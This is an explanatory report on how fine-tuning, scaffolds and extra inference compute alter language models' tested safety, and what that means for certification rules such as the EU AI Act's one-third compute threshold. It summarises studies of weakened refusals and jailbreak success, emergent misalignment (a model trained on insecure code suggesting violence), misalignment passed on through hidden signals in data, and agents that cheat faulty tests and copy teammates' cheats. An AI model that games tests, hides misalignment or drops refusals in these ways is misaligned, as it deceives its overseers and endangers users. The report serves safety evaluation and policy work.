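In an early demonstration in 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), both models gave more harmful answers afterwards, although the data was innocuous. Researchers have since found the same effect in many newer models and looked for its cause.

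A fine-tuning dataset pairs prompts with the answers a developer wants, and training measures only how well the model reproduces those answers. If an adjustment improves the answers but also makes the model less likely to refuse requests, training will not correct this unless the developer has included examples of refusals.

Fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals more than other skills. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes an experiment on two versions of a Llama 3 model that at first refused every harmful request in the test. After the researchers trained each version on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers) rose from zero to 85.7% in one version and 59.6% in the other. Two other skills that models had acquired through training, answering science questions and recalling news articles, declined much less. The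 paper attributes this to fragile "output-side routing", roughly the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

Other explanations are compatible with this one. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of neurons, the network's individual units, accounts for much of a model's refusal behaviour. Behaviour that depends on so few components is presumably easy to disturb by accident. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) lists several more explanations from earlier research, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If so, fine-tuning on a dataset in which every answer starts helpfully could undo much of that training.

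Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning makes a model less safe because of the data or because of the process itself. They kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the original answers with ones from the model they were about to train. The model lost far less safety when trained on its own answers, and with Dolly it even became safer at first. Unfamiliar content or style therefore seems to matter more than further training itself. This is a concern for the hospital's model in the earlier example, because clinical notes in doctors' shorthand look nothing like a chatbot's usual prose.

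Individual training examples also differ in their effects. *DataShield* (2026) ranks harmless examples by how far each one shifts a model's internal activity towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples were safer than the originals, while those trained on the 1,000 highest-ranked were much less safe. Someone reading the data might notice nothing wrong with either group, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that tools that screen for toxic content can miss such examples. A certification body therefore could not clear a dataset just by checking that it contains nothing objectionable.

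### Declines in specialised models

Behrouzi and colleagues compared ten publicly available fine-tuned models with their originals, using 1,000 prompts written to get round refusals. On average, the prompts succeeded 44.5% of the time on the originals and 53.8% of the time on the fine-tuned models. The success rate rose in nine of the ten pairs, by 2.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and fell by 8.4 points in the other, where the model had been adapted for Russian.

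*SafeGene* (2026) reports a similar average change under more controlled conditions. After the researchers fine-tuned models from five families on four ordinary tasks, attack success rose from 32.2% to 39.9%.

Several groups have studied medical models, which are closest to the hospital example. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant made by training a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares published medical models with the general models they came from, using high-risk medical questions. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) makes the same comparison using Japanese conversations in which the user presses the model over three turns.

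| Study | Original model | Measure | Original | Medical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTune* | Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| Behrouzi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Attack success | 54.2% | 64.7% |
| Behrouzi and colleagues | Phi-4 | Attack success | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe responses | 1.6% | 61.2% (UltraMedical) |
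| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe responses | 1.6% | 4.8% (another version) |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-8B | Safety score (higher is safer) | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-32B | Safety score (higher is safer) | 6.40 | 4.85 |

Tested safety fell in all seven comparisons, but by very different amounts in two medical versions of the same Llama-3.1-8B model. Knowing that someone has fine-tuned a model for medicine therefore doesn't help much in estimating how much safety it has lost.

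The clinical assistant in *SafeTune* began to answer questions such as how to make illegal substances. Its score on a test of medical knowledge fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that checked just that score would have missed the problem.

### Cases where safety held or improved

Medical fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the models they came from, but that UltraMedical was safer. This appears to conflict with the table above, where an UltraMedical model has the worst result. The two studies used different questions and possibly different model sizes, so both results could be correct.

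Han and Takahashi used 15 sets of test questions to audit public models derived from two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The Llama derivatives lost an average of 4.9 points on refusing harmful requests. The Qwen derivatives gained 0.7 points on that measure but lost 20.1 on answering harmless requests. One Qwen derivative, which its developer had fine-tuned to call software functions, gained 18.5 points on refusing harmful requests and lost 29.7 on answering harmless ones. A certificate based only on refusals of harmful requests would count this as a large improvement, but a hospital would not want a model that refuses to discuss opioid doses with a doctor.

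These averages are a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and included some whose makers had deliberately weakened refusals. They also counted a version of Llama-3.2-1B that its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions. They conclude that the losses were systematic but "not a uniform safety collapse". In their test, a Russian-language model called Vikhr was safer than the model it was fine-tuned from. This is apparently the same Vikhr model that improved in Behrouzi and colleagues' test.

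In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions from four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Another AI model flagged the harmful answers. Training on school maths problems cut the share of harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5% in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The same training raised the share from 5.1% to 6.9% (from about 94 answers to 128) in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Training the Llama model on science questions lowered its share from 5.1% to 3.6%.

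### Results vary with the run and the test

Some of this disagreement comes from chance. Training programs use a random seed, a number that determines details such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Developers usually treat the choice of seed as trivial. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds, saving a total of 150 versions of two open-weight models. They then tested these versions on the 440 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark.

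Fine-tuning on human-written answers substantially increased compliance with harmful requests in every case, but the size of the increase was less certain. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with either 73% or 82% of the requests depending only on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. With a certification limit of 75%, the same data and settings could have produced a model that passed or one that failed.

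A single fine-tuned model can also answer the same question differently each time, because most systems choose their words partly at random. In one example from Fraser and colleagues, a model rebuked a user for asking it to insult Asian students, but on another attempt it wrote the insults. Results from repeated tests of the same model varied more after fine-tuning. A testing body that asks each question only once could therefore underestimate the risk, and more so for a fine-tuned model than for the original.

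The choice of benchmark can even reverse the result. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the Llama model trained on maths scored as clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another benchmark. The choice of judge matters too. The study used one judge to check for harmful content and another to check for compliance with the request, and for the smallest model, the two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions as training went on. A model can comply with an unsafe request without producing anything harmful, for example by giving only general information and a warning.

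Automatic judges also make mistakes when a model stops producing sensible text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. Some of the models then replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. This probably explains much of the smaller Qwen model's apparent rise in harmful answers, from 27.0% to 48.7%. The model had become useless for conversation, which is a real defect but a different one from giving harmful answers.

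The two studies also disagree about the effect of longer training. Fraser and colleagues found that harmful compliance stayed high or kept rising with more passes through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually worsened in the first one or two passes and then recovered. The studies used different data and tests, and nobody has yet explained the recovery.

### Added capability

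Developers fine-tune models to make them better at particular tasks, and they usually succeed. The Llama model fine-tuned on maths problems improved its score on them from 45.9% to 68.5%. This matters for a certificate if a finding depends on the model's ignorance. A testing body might conclude that a model could give little help with a dangerous task because it lacks the necessary knowledge, which fine-tuning on specialist material could then supply.

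There is less evidence that fine-tuning makes harmful answers more usable than that it reduces refusals. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* argues that specialised models can make harmful answers more usable. In the UltraMedical version of Llama, the rate of actionable harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 47.5%. But nearly all of the original model's few unsafe answers were also actionable, so the increase mainly reflects fewer refusals. Han and Takahashi found that general knowledge and reasoning fell by an average of about 9 points in both model families they tested, which suggests that narrow training often reduces a small model's other abilities.

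Some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model before release. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) includes tests with hazardous biological knowledge, and its ethics statement warns that findings about when "forgotten knowledge recovers" could help people identify vulnerable models. A certificate that relied on removing such knowledge would need to state whether testers had also checked the model after further training.

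### Emergent misalignment and other side effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave alarming answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their account in January 2026 (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*).

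Later studies have confirmed the effect but have not shown that it is general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models, collecting over a million responses. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to rule out damage that any fine-tuning might do. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned with both random seeds. Three other models did so with one seed.

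The subject of the training data made a large difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became more misaligned, but only seven also became less truthful. The misalignment is less surprising because advice that endangers patients is close to the test questions, which were about harm.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects in more detail. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with questions from outside each dataset's subject. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes are hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning method may have reached too little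 of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture to have much effect, and Ministral also lost general ability, which could account for some of its bad answers.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results may not conflict, because the largest model in the first study has 70 billion parameters and the correlation in the second depends mostly on models with more than 200 billion.

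A certificate that reports only a single overall score can miss these changes. Many earlier studies relied on eight questions from the original experiment. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions and found that 68% of the pairs differed substantially in at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, yet had become more discriminatory.

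Researchers disagree about how fundamental the phenomenon is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data, so some of it may be an artefact of how people build and test these models. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) identified three network components that play a similar role in models fine-tuned on different subjects. This suggests a common mechanism, although the components were only partly interchangeable.

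For a company with good data, emergent misalignment is a smaller risk than weakened refusals. When Domingues and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, the eight behaviours hardly changed. But a company may not know how good its data is. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated lists of numbers. Another model became misaligned after training on the lists, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Anyone who fine-tunes on text from another AI model may therefore need to know how that model behaves, because inspecting the text may not be enough.

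Repeating the original test may not reveal the problem either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use to prevent misalignment. The methods reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only in certain contexts, including innocent ones. A model would pass a test that didn't include those contexts.

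More ordinary side effects of fine-tuning could matter just as much to a hospital. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures, including handling contradictory information and treating demographic groups alike. The fine-tuning appears to have amplified existing biases.

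### Hosted fine-tuning

A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers can check each result before anyone uses it. Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the same data that had made the open-weight models less safe, and on average it became safer. According to OpenAI's log, the company evaluated each new model against its usage policies before making it available. The researchers infer that OpenAI had built in additional safeguards, but they could not see what these were. The fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful answers, but some contained insults and threats that the researchers had not seen from the original.

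These checks have limits. Schreiber and Goldstein used the same company's service to reproduce emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Deceptive answers rose by 23.1 percentage points, and the service still let the researchers use the model.

OpenAI is closing this route. According to its list of planned retirements, customers will lose the ability to start fine-tuning jobs themselves on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they came from, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's user forum. Some could therefore remain in use long after outsiders can no longer repeat the experiments. The hosted models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so it is largely unknown how today's leading models would respond to fine-tuning.

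### What the original test still predicts

An original model's score partly predicts its fine-tuned version's score. Across Behrouzi and colleagues' ten pairs, attack success rates before and after fine-tuning have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Models that resisted attacks better than the others usually still did so after fine-tuning.

But a model normally earns a certificate by meeting a fixed requirement, and the original score is much less useful for predicting whether a fine-tuned version will still meet it. Suppose the requirement had been an attack success rate below 30%. Three of the ten originals would have qualified, with rates of 22.0%, 25.2% and 25.7%. After fine-tuning, their rates rose to 26.3%, 39.9% and 58.0% respectively, so only the first would still have qualified. The two with the lowest original rates happened to change least,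 but a buyer who saw only the certificates could not have known that the third model would become more than twice as vulnerable.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that measuring a model's internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning helped predict how well its answers to those questions would score afterwards. A testing body with access to the weights might one day use such measurements to warn that a model's safety is fragile, but they would not replace a test of the finished product.

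How well a finding carries over also depends on the property tested. Subject knowledge seems to survive best, as with the clinical assistant that kept its medical score, although very small models can lose much of their general ability. Findings on whether a model refuses harmful requests, or wrongly refuses harmless ones, carry over poorly. A certificate about dangerous requests would not have covered deception or bias, so for those there may be no original result to compare against. Fine-tuning doesn't alter a filter that runs separately from the model, but the downstream developer has to keep the filter in place and check that it still catches the new model's harmful answers.

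The hospital's model had a certificate for refusing dangerous requests. If the requirement was 99 refusals in 100, a decline of two percentage points would breach it, and most of the medical models above declined by far more on their own tests. The software company would need to repeat the refusal test on its own weights, asking each question several times and checking that the replies make sense. Even then, the result would apply only to those weights. Training again on the same notes with a different random seed would produce a new model whose refusal rate could be several points higher or lower.

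## How scaffolding changes a model's tested safety

A new scaffold can make a model more or less safe without changing its weights. The effect depends on the model, the scaffold and the task, and an average across models can hide large changes in both directions. A scaffold can also make a model more capable, which matters for any certificate that relies on what the model cannot do.

### How the same weights behave differently

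A scaffold assembles the text a model receives, acts on the model's replies and often repeats this many times before a task ends. It can therefore change the model's input, what the model can do, how long it works and which other agents it interacts with.

In the hospital product, the model receives a doctor's question together with the patient's record, standing instructions and earlier messages. If this input becomes too long, many scaffolds replace the older parts with a summary, which might leave out an allergy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested such compression on a benchmark in which models write whole programs. It lowered two models' scores by 4.9 and 3.9 percentage points, probably because the models lost details they needed later.

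Tools let a model act on its answers, so a wrong dose can end up in a draft medication order instead of a chat reply. They also bring in outside text, where a stranger may have planted instructions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, therefore treats safety as a property of the model, the scaffold and the environment together.

A scaffold can also give a model one attempt at a task or hundreds. It may run several copies of the model that divide the work and check each other, or connect the model to agents from other companies. Those agents' messages become part of the model's input and can influence it as a user's instructions do.

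### Six models in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six leading models directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks that tested for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and the ability to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the main hypotheses and decided to treat an average change of less than 2 percentage points as practically no change.

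In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers them in separate calls that don't include the original question, and combines the results in a final call.

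On average, models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both changes were within the 2-point margin. With map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The table shows how much the effect varied between models.

| Model | Safe answers, asked directly | Change with ReAct (points) | Change with critic (points) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
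|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The differences were even larger on single benchmarks. With map-reduce, the rate at which Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rate on the same questions rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average across models rose by only 0.4 points, so anyone who relied on it would have missed both changes.

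Although the critic's average effect was small, it reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the bias questions that come with a passage containing the answer. Gringras then ran a follow-up that kept the number of calls to the model the same and changed only the reviewing instructions. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions in all six models, by 2 to 22 points. Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised truthfulness scores in all six, by up to 19 points. The mildest instructions changed scores on the bias questions by less than 4 points. The wording of a scaffold's prompts can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

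### Why question format matters

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split a question. Gringras traced a sample of runs and found answer options in at most 4% of the inputs to the intermediate calls. The calls without options answered an open-ended question, and the final call had to match their answers to the options.

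To measure the effect of the missing answer options, Gringras put them back into every intermediate prompt for 200 questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored, recovering about 91% of the loss. DeepSeek and Mistral recovered nearly two-thirds of their losses, GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from the missing options, though the restored prompts also differed in other ways.

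Another experiment changed the format without splitting the questions. Scores were safer when the same questions were open-ended rather than multiple choice, by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. Removing the options raised scores here, the opposite of the map-reduce result, so the lower scores in map-reduce probably come from the mismatch between the intermediate answers and the final choice.

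The problem behind the 7.3-point fall can also occur outside exam questions. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's model to choose between the three antibiotics that a patient can tolerate. If the scaffold passes on only the question "What treats this infection?", it drops the restriction to those three drugs in the same way.

### What the study leaves open about severe risks

Gringras calls the four properties proxies and did not test whether scaffolds change a model's ability to help with weapons, attack computers or deceive its developers. The closest evidence comes from the refusal benchmark. With map-reduce, the average score rose by 8.4 points as some models refused fewer harmless requests, but Llama 4's refusal rate for dangerous requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

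The scaffolds were also simpler than many commercial ones. The ReAct agent could not search the web or send messages, and it used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with complete logs. Its near-zero average effect is therefore weak evidence about an agent that can read patients' records. Gringras also built much of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. The map-reduce effect is smaller without that model, but still 5.6 points.

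In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five scaffolds built for scientific research, and tried each request three times. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the requests. Three of the scaffolds raised this to 20%, 24% and 72%, while a fourth left it at 2%. None of the five raised the figure for GPT-6 Luna, the newest model in the study. The researchers do not know which parts of the scaffolds weakened the refusals, and they used AI judges instead of chemists to assess the answers.

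Results from other benchmarks differ on how much the scaffold matters compared with the model. *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports that attacks on the same model can succeed more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. *ActBench* (2026) found that changing the model affected safety more than changing the scaffold. Testing the model alone is still useful, but it can't replace testing the product.

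### The influence of other agents

Many companies now run agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined how this affects reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

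Most of Vaid's 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, including a faulty one. Among agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

Vaid confirmed the effect by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other tasks or other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

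GPT-5.6 Luna's starting cheating rate of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a single sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents did more to prevent cheating than the reviewer's rejections, especially if they arrived before the system had accepted a cheat.

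In larger networks, each of 256 agents could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. Vaid used only programming problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unclear how often cheating spreads between agents in ordinary use.

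The habit also seems to depend on what is in the agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation than agents that had not (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. A certification body that tested the model alone would probably miss this behaviour, and comparing the weights before and after would not help, because they had not changed.

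### Capability gains from tools and scaffolds

If a model was found unable to do something dangerous, such as carry out a certain kind of cyber-attack, that finding may no longer hold once the model has better tools or has been fine-tuned on specialist material.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five ways to improve a trained model: tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing between several attempts, and better fine-tuning data. It compares them by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed to get the same result. If a model trained with computation *C* performs as well after the improvement as an unimproved model trained with *C′*, the "compute-equivalent gain" is *C′/C*.

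For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had been trained with about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the improvements in the review had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains usually applied to particular tasks, whereas extra training tends to help more generally. To allow for later improvements, they suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers would introduce protective measures before a model reached dangerous capabilities.

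In recent tests, the same model has scored very differently in different scaffolds. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold called Latch. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) cites a software benchmark on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialised scaffold and 34% in a general-purpose one.

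Other studies found that scaffolds had much less effect on how well models performed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of software repairs, the choice between three scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, although it could double the amount of text a model processed for each solved task. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests models on investment banking work, also found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time.

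Differences between tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues compared a basic scaffold with a more complex, commercial-style one, using ten models. On routine software repairs, the complex scaffold's advantage generally shrank as models improved, falling in one model family from about 6 points to 2.7. On more open-ended work, only the stronger models consistently benefited. When the two strongest models had to write whole programs, better scaffolds added between 6 and 9 points. A certification body therefore shouldn't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

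It is not safe to test a model in one scaffold and apply the result to another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently models ranked across different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another.

### More computation per task

A user can also make a model more capable by letting it work for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using results from 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, they raised the limit on tokens per attempt to between ten and a thousand times the usual level and let models submit answers repeatedly. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual limits, and newer models usually scored higher with large token budgets.

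According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. AISI rates cyber-attack tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. It estimates that the longest task the best models can complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

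In AISI's tests of simulated attacks, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. AISI noted that the operator needed no particular technical skill, so anyone who can pay for the tokens can make this change. If testers certify that a model cannot complete a certain attack, the certificate should therefore include the token limit they used. AISI acknowledges that the 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold it uses to compare models understate what the models can do.

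More computation does not help with every task. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual computation limit. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Extra computation may therefore do little to improve the hospital model's medical answers, even if it would make the model much better at finding weaknesses in the hospital's network.

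### Rules based on weights or on every edit

If certification depended only on the weights, the hospital software company would need a new certificate after fine-tuning but not after adding the prescribing tool. It could then raise the token limit twentyfold and add a second agent without recertifying. A certificate for GPT-5.2 would also still apply inside the scaffold that raised its rate of harmful answers from 2% to 72%.

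The opposite rule would end certification after any change to the configuration. Lee and colleagues come close to this rule when they recommend that developers revisit safety tests whenever the model, system instructions, tools or control logic change. That is sensible advice for a laboratory, but as a legal rule it would end certifications constantly. Many system prompts include the date, so they change every day. The hospital's scaffold inserts a different record for each patient, which changes the model's input with every request.

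Even if the rule ignored dates and patients' records, it would require too many re-tests to manage. If each of the roughly 18,000 customers of Microsoft's model-modifying service edited its instructions once a month, certification bodies would face about 216,000 re-tests a year from that service alone. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation can burden smaller developers disproportionately.

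Exempting short edits would not solve the problem, because an edit's length is a poor guide to its effect. Most reviewers would consider the sentence about accepting code routine, but it raised cheating in Vaid's experiments. By contrast, adding several steps with mild reviewing instructions hardly changed the results on bias in Gringras's follow-up.

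## Which changes should end an approval

A certification scheme needs a rule, called a trigger, for deciding whether a change requires disclosure, re-testing or a new certification. A trigger based only on changes to the weights would miss new tools and prompts, but testing every edit would overwhelm the testers. Other triggers depend on how much computation the change used, what the product is now for, or how its behaviour has changed. European Union law already uses several of these triggers, which makes it the most developed example.

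### Any change at all

Under the simplest rule, a certification ends as soon as anything in the tested configuration changes. A new tool or a higher token limit would end it, as would fine-tuning. Nobody has to judge whether a change is important, and an inspector can check for a lapse by comparing the product with the record of what the testers examined. The FCC now applies a version of this rule to companies on its Covered List.

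An any-change rule does not cover changes outside the certified product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where AI systems from different vendors pass results to each other. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, the ward system may get worse at spotting patients in trouble, even though nobody has changed it. The rule would end the certification of the recalibrated system, which may have improved, and leave the ward system certified.

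AI agents can also change while in use, for example by accumulating memories or adjusting to feedback. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that expected adaptation is hard to distinguish from a modification of the product. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements.

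If any change to the certified configuration ends the approval, a company could evade the rule by keeping that configuration small. Suppose the hospital product's system prompt tells the model to follow "current guidance", which the software loads from an outside document. The company could then rewrite the guidance without altering anything certified. A certification body could object, but it would need a way to distinguish that document from a patient's record, which is also loaded from outside the configuration.

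The rule also gives companies a reason to leave known faults unfixed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues against halting updates because an unchanged system becomes less suited to its surroundings as they change.

### The EU's one-third rule for computation

The AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, but it does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream developer becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is the use of more than a third as much computation as the original training.

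Crossing this line gives the downstream developer a provider's duties but does not end a certification. The European Commission (2025) limits those duties to the modification. For models without systemic risk, they are mainly paperwork. The developer has to document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the new data. If the original model posed systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, the Commission presumes the same of the modified one. The developer must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

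When a downstream developer does not know and cannot estimate how much computation went into the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not.

Some older summaries give different figures because the Commission released a draft for consultation in April 2025, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, the draft suggested 10²² operations as the threshold for a general-purpose model. In the final version, the one-third test applies only to downstream developers. A provider's later changes to its own model never create a new model, but the provider's duties continue.

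The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### The hospital's model under the one-third rule

For typical large language models, the Commission accepts the rule of thumb used earlier for the hospital's model, 6 × parameters × tokens. By this estimate, the original training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and the fine-tuning on clinical notes took 4.2 × 10¹⁸. The threshold is a third of the original training compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 500,000 times what the fine-tuning used.

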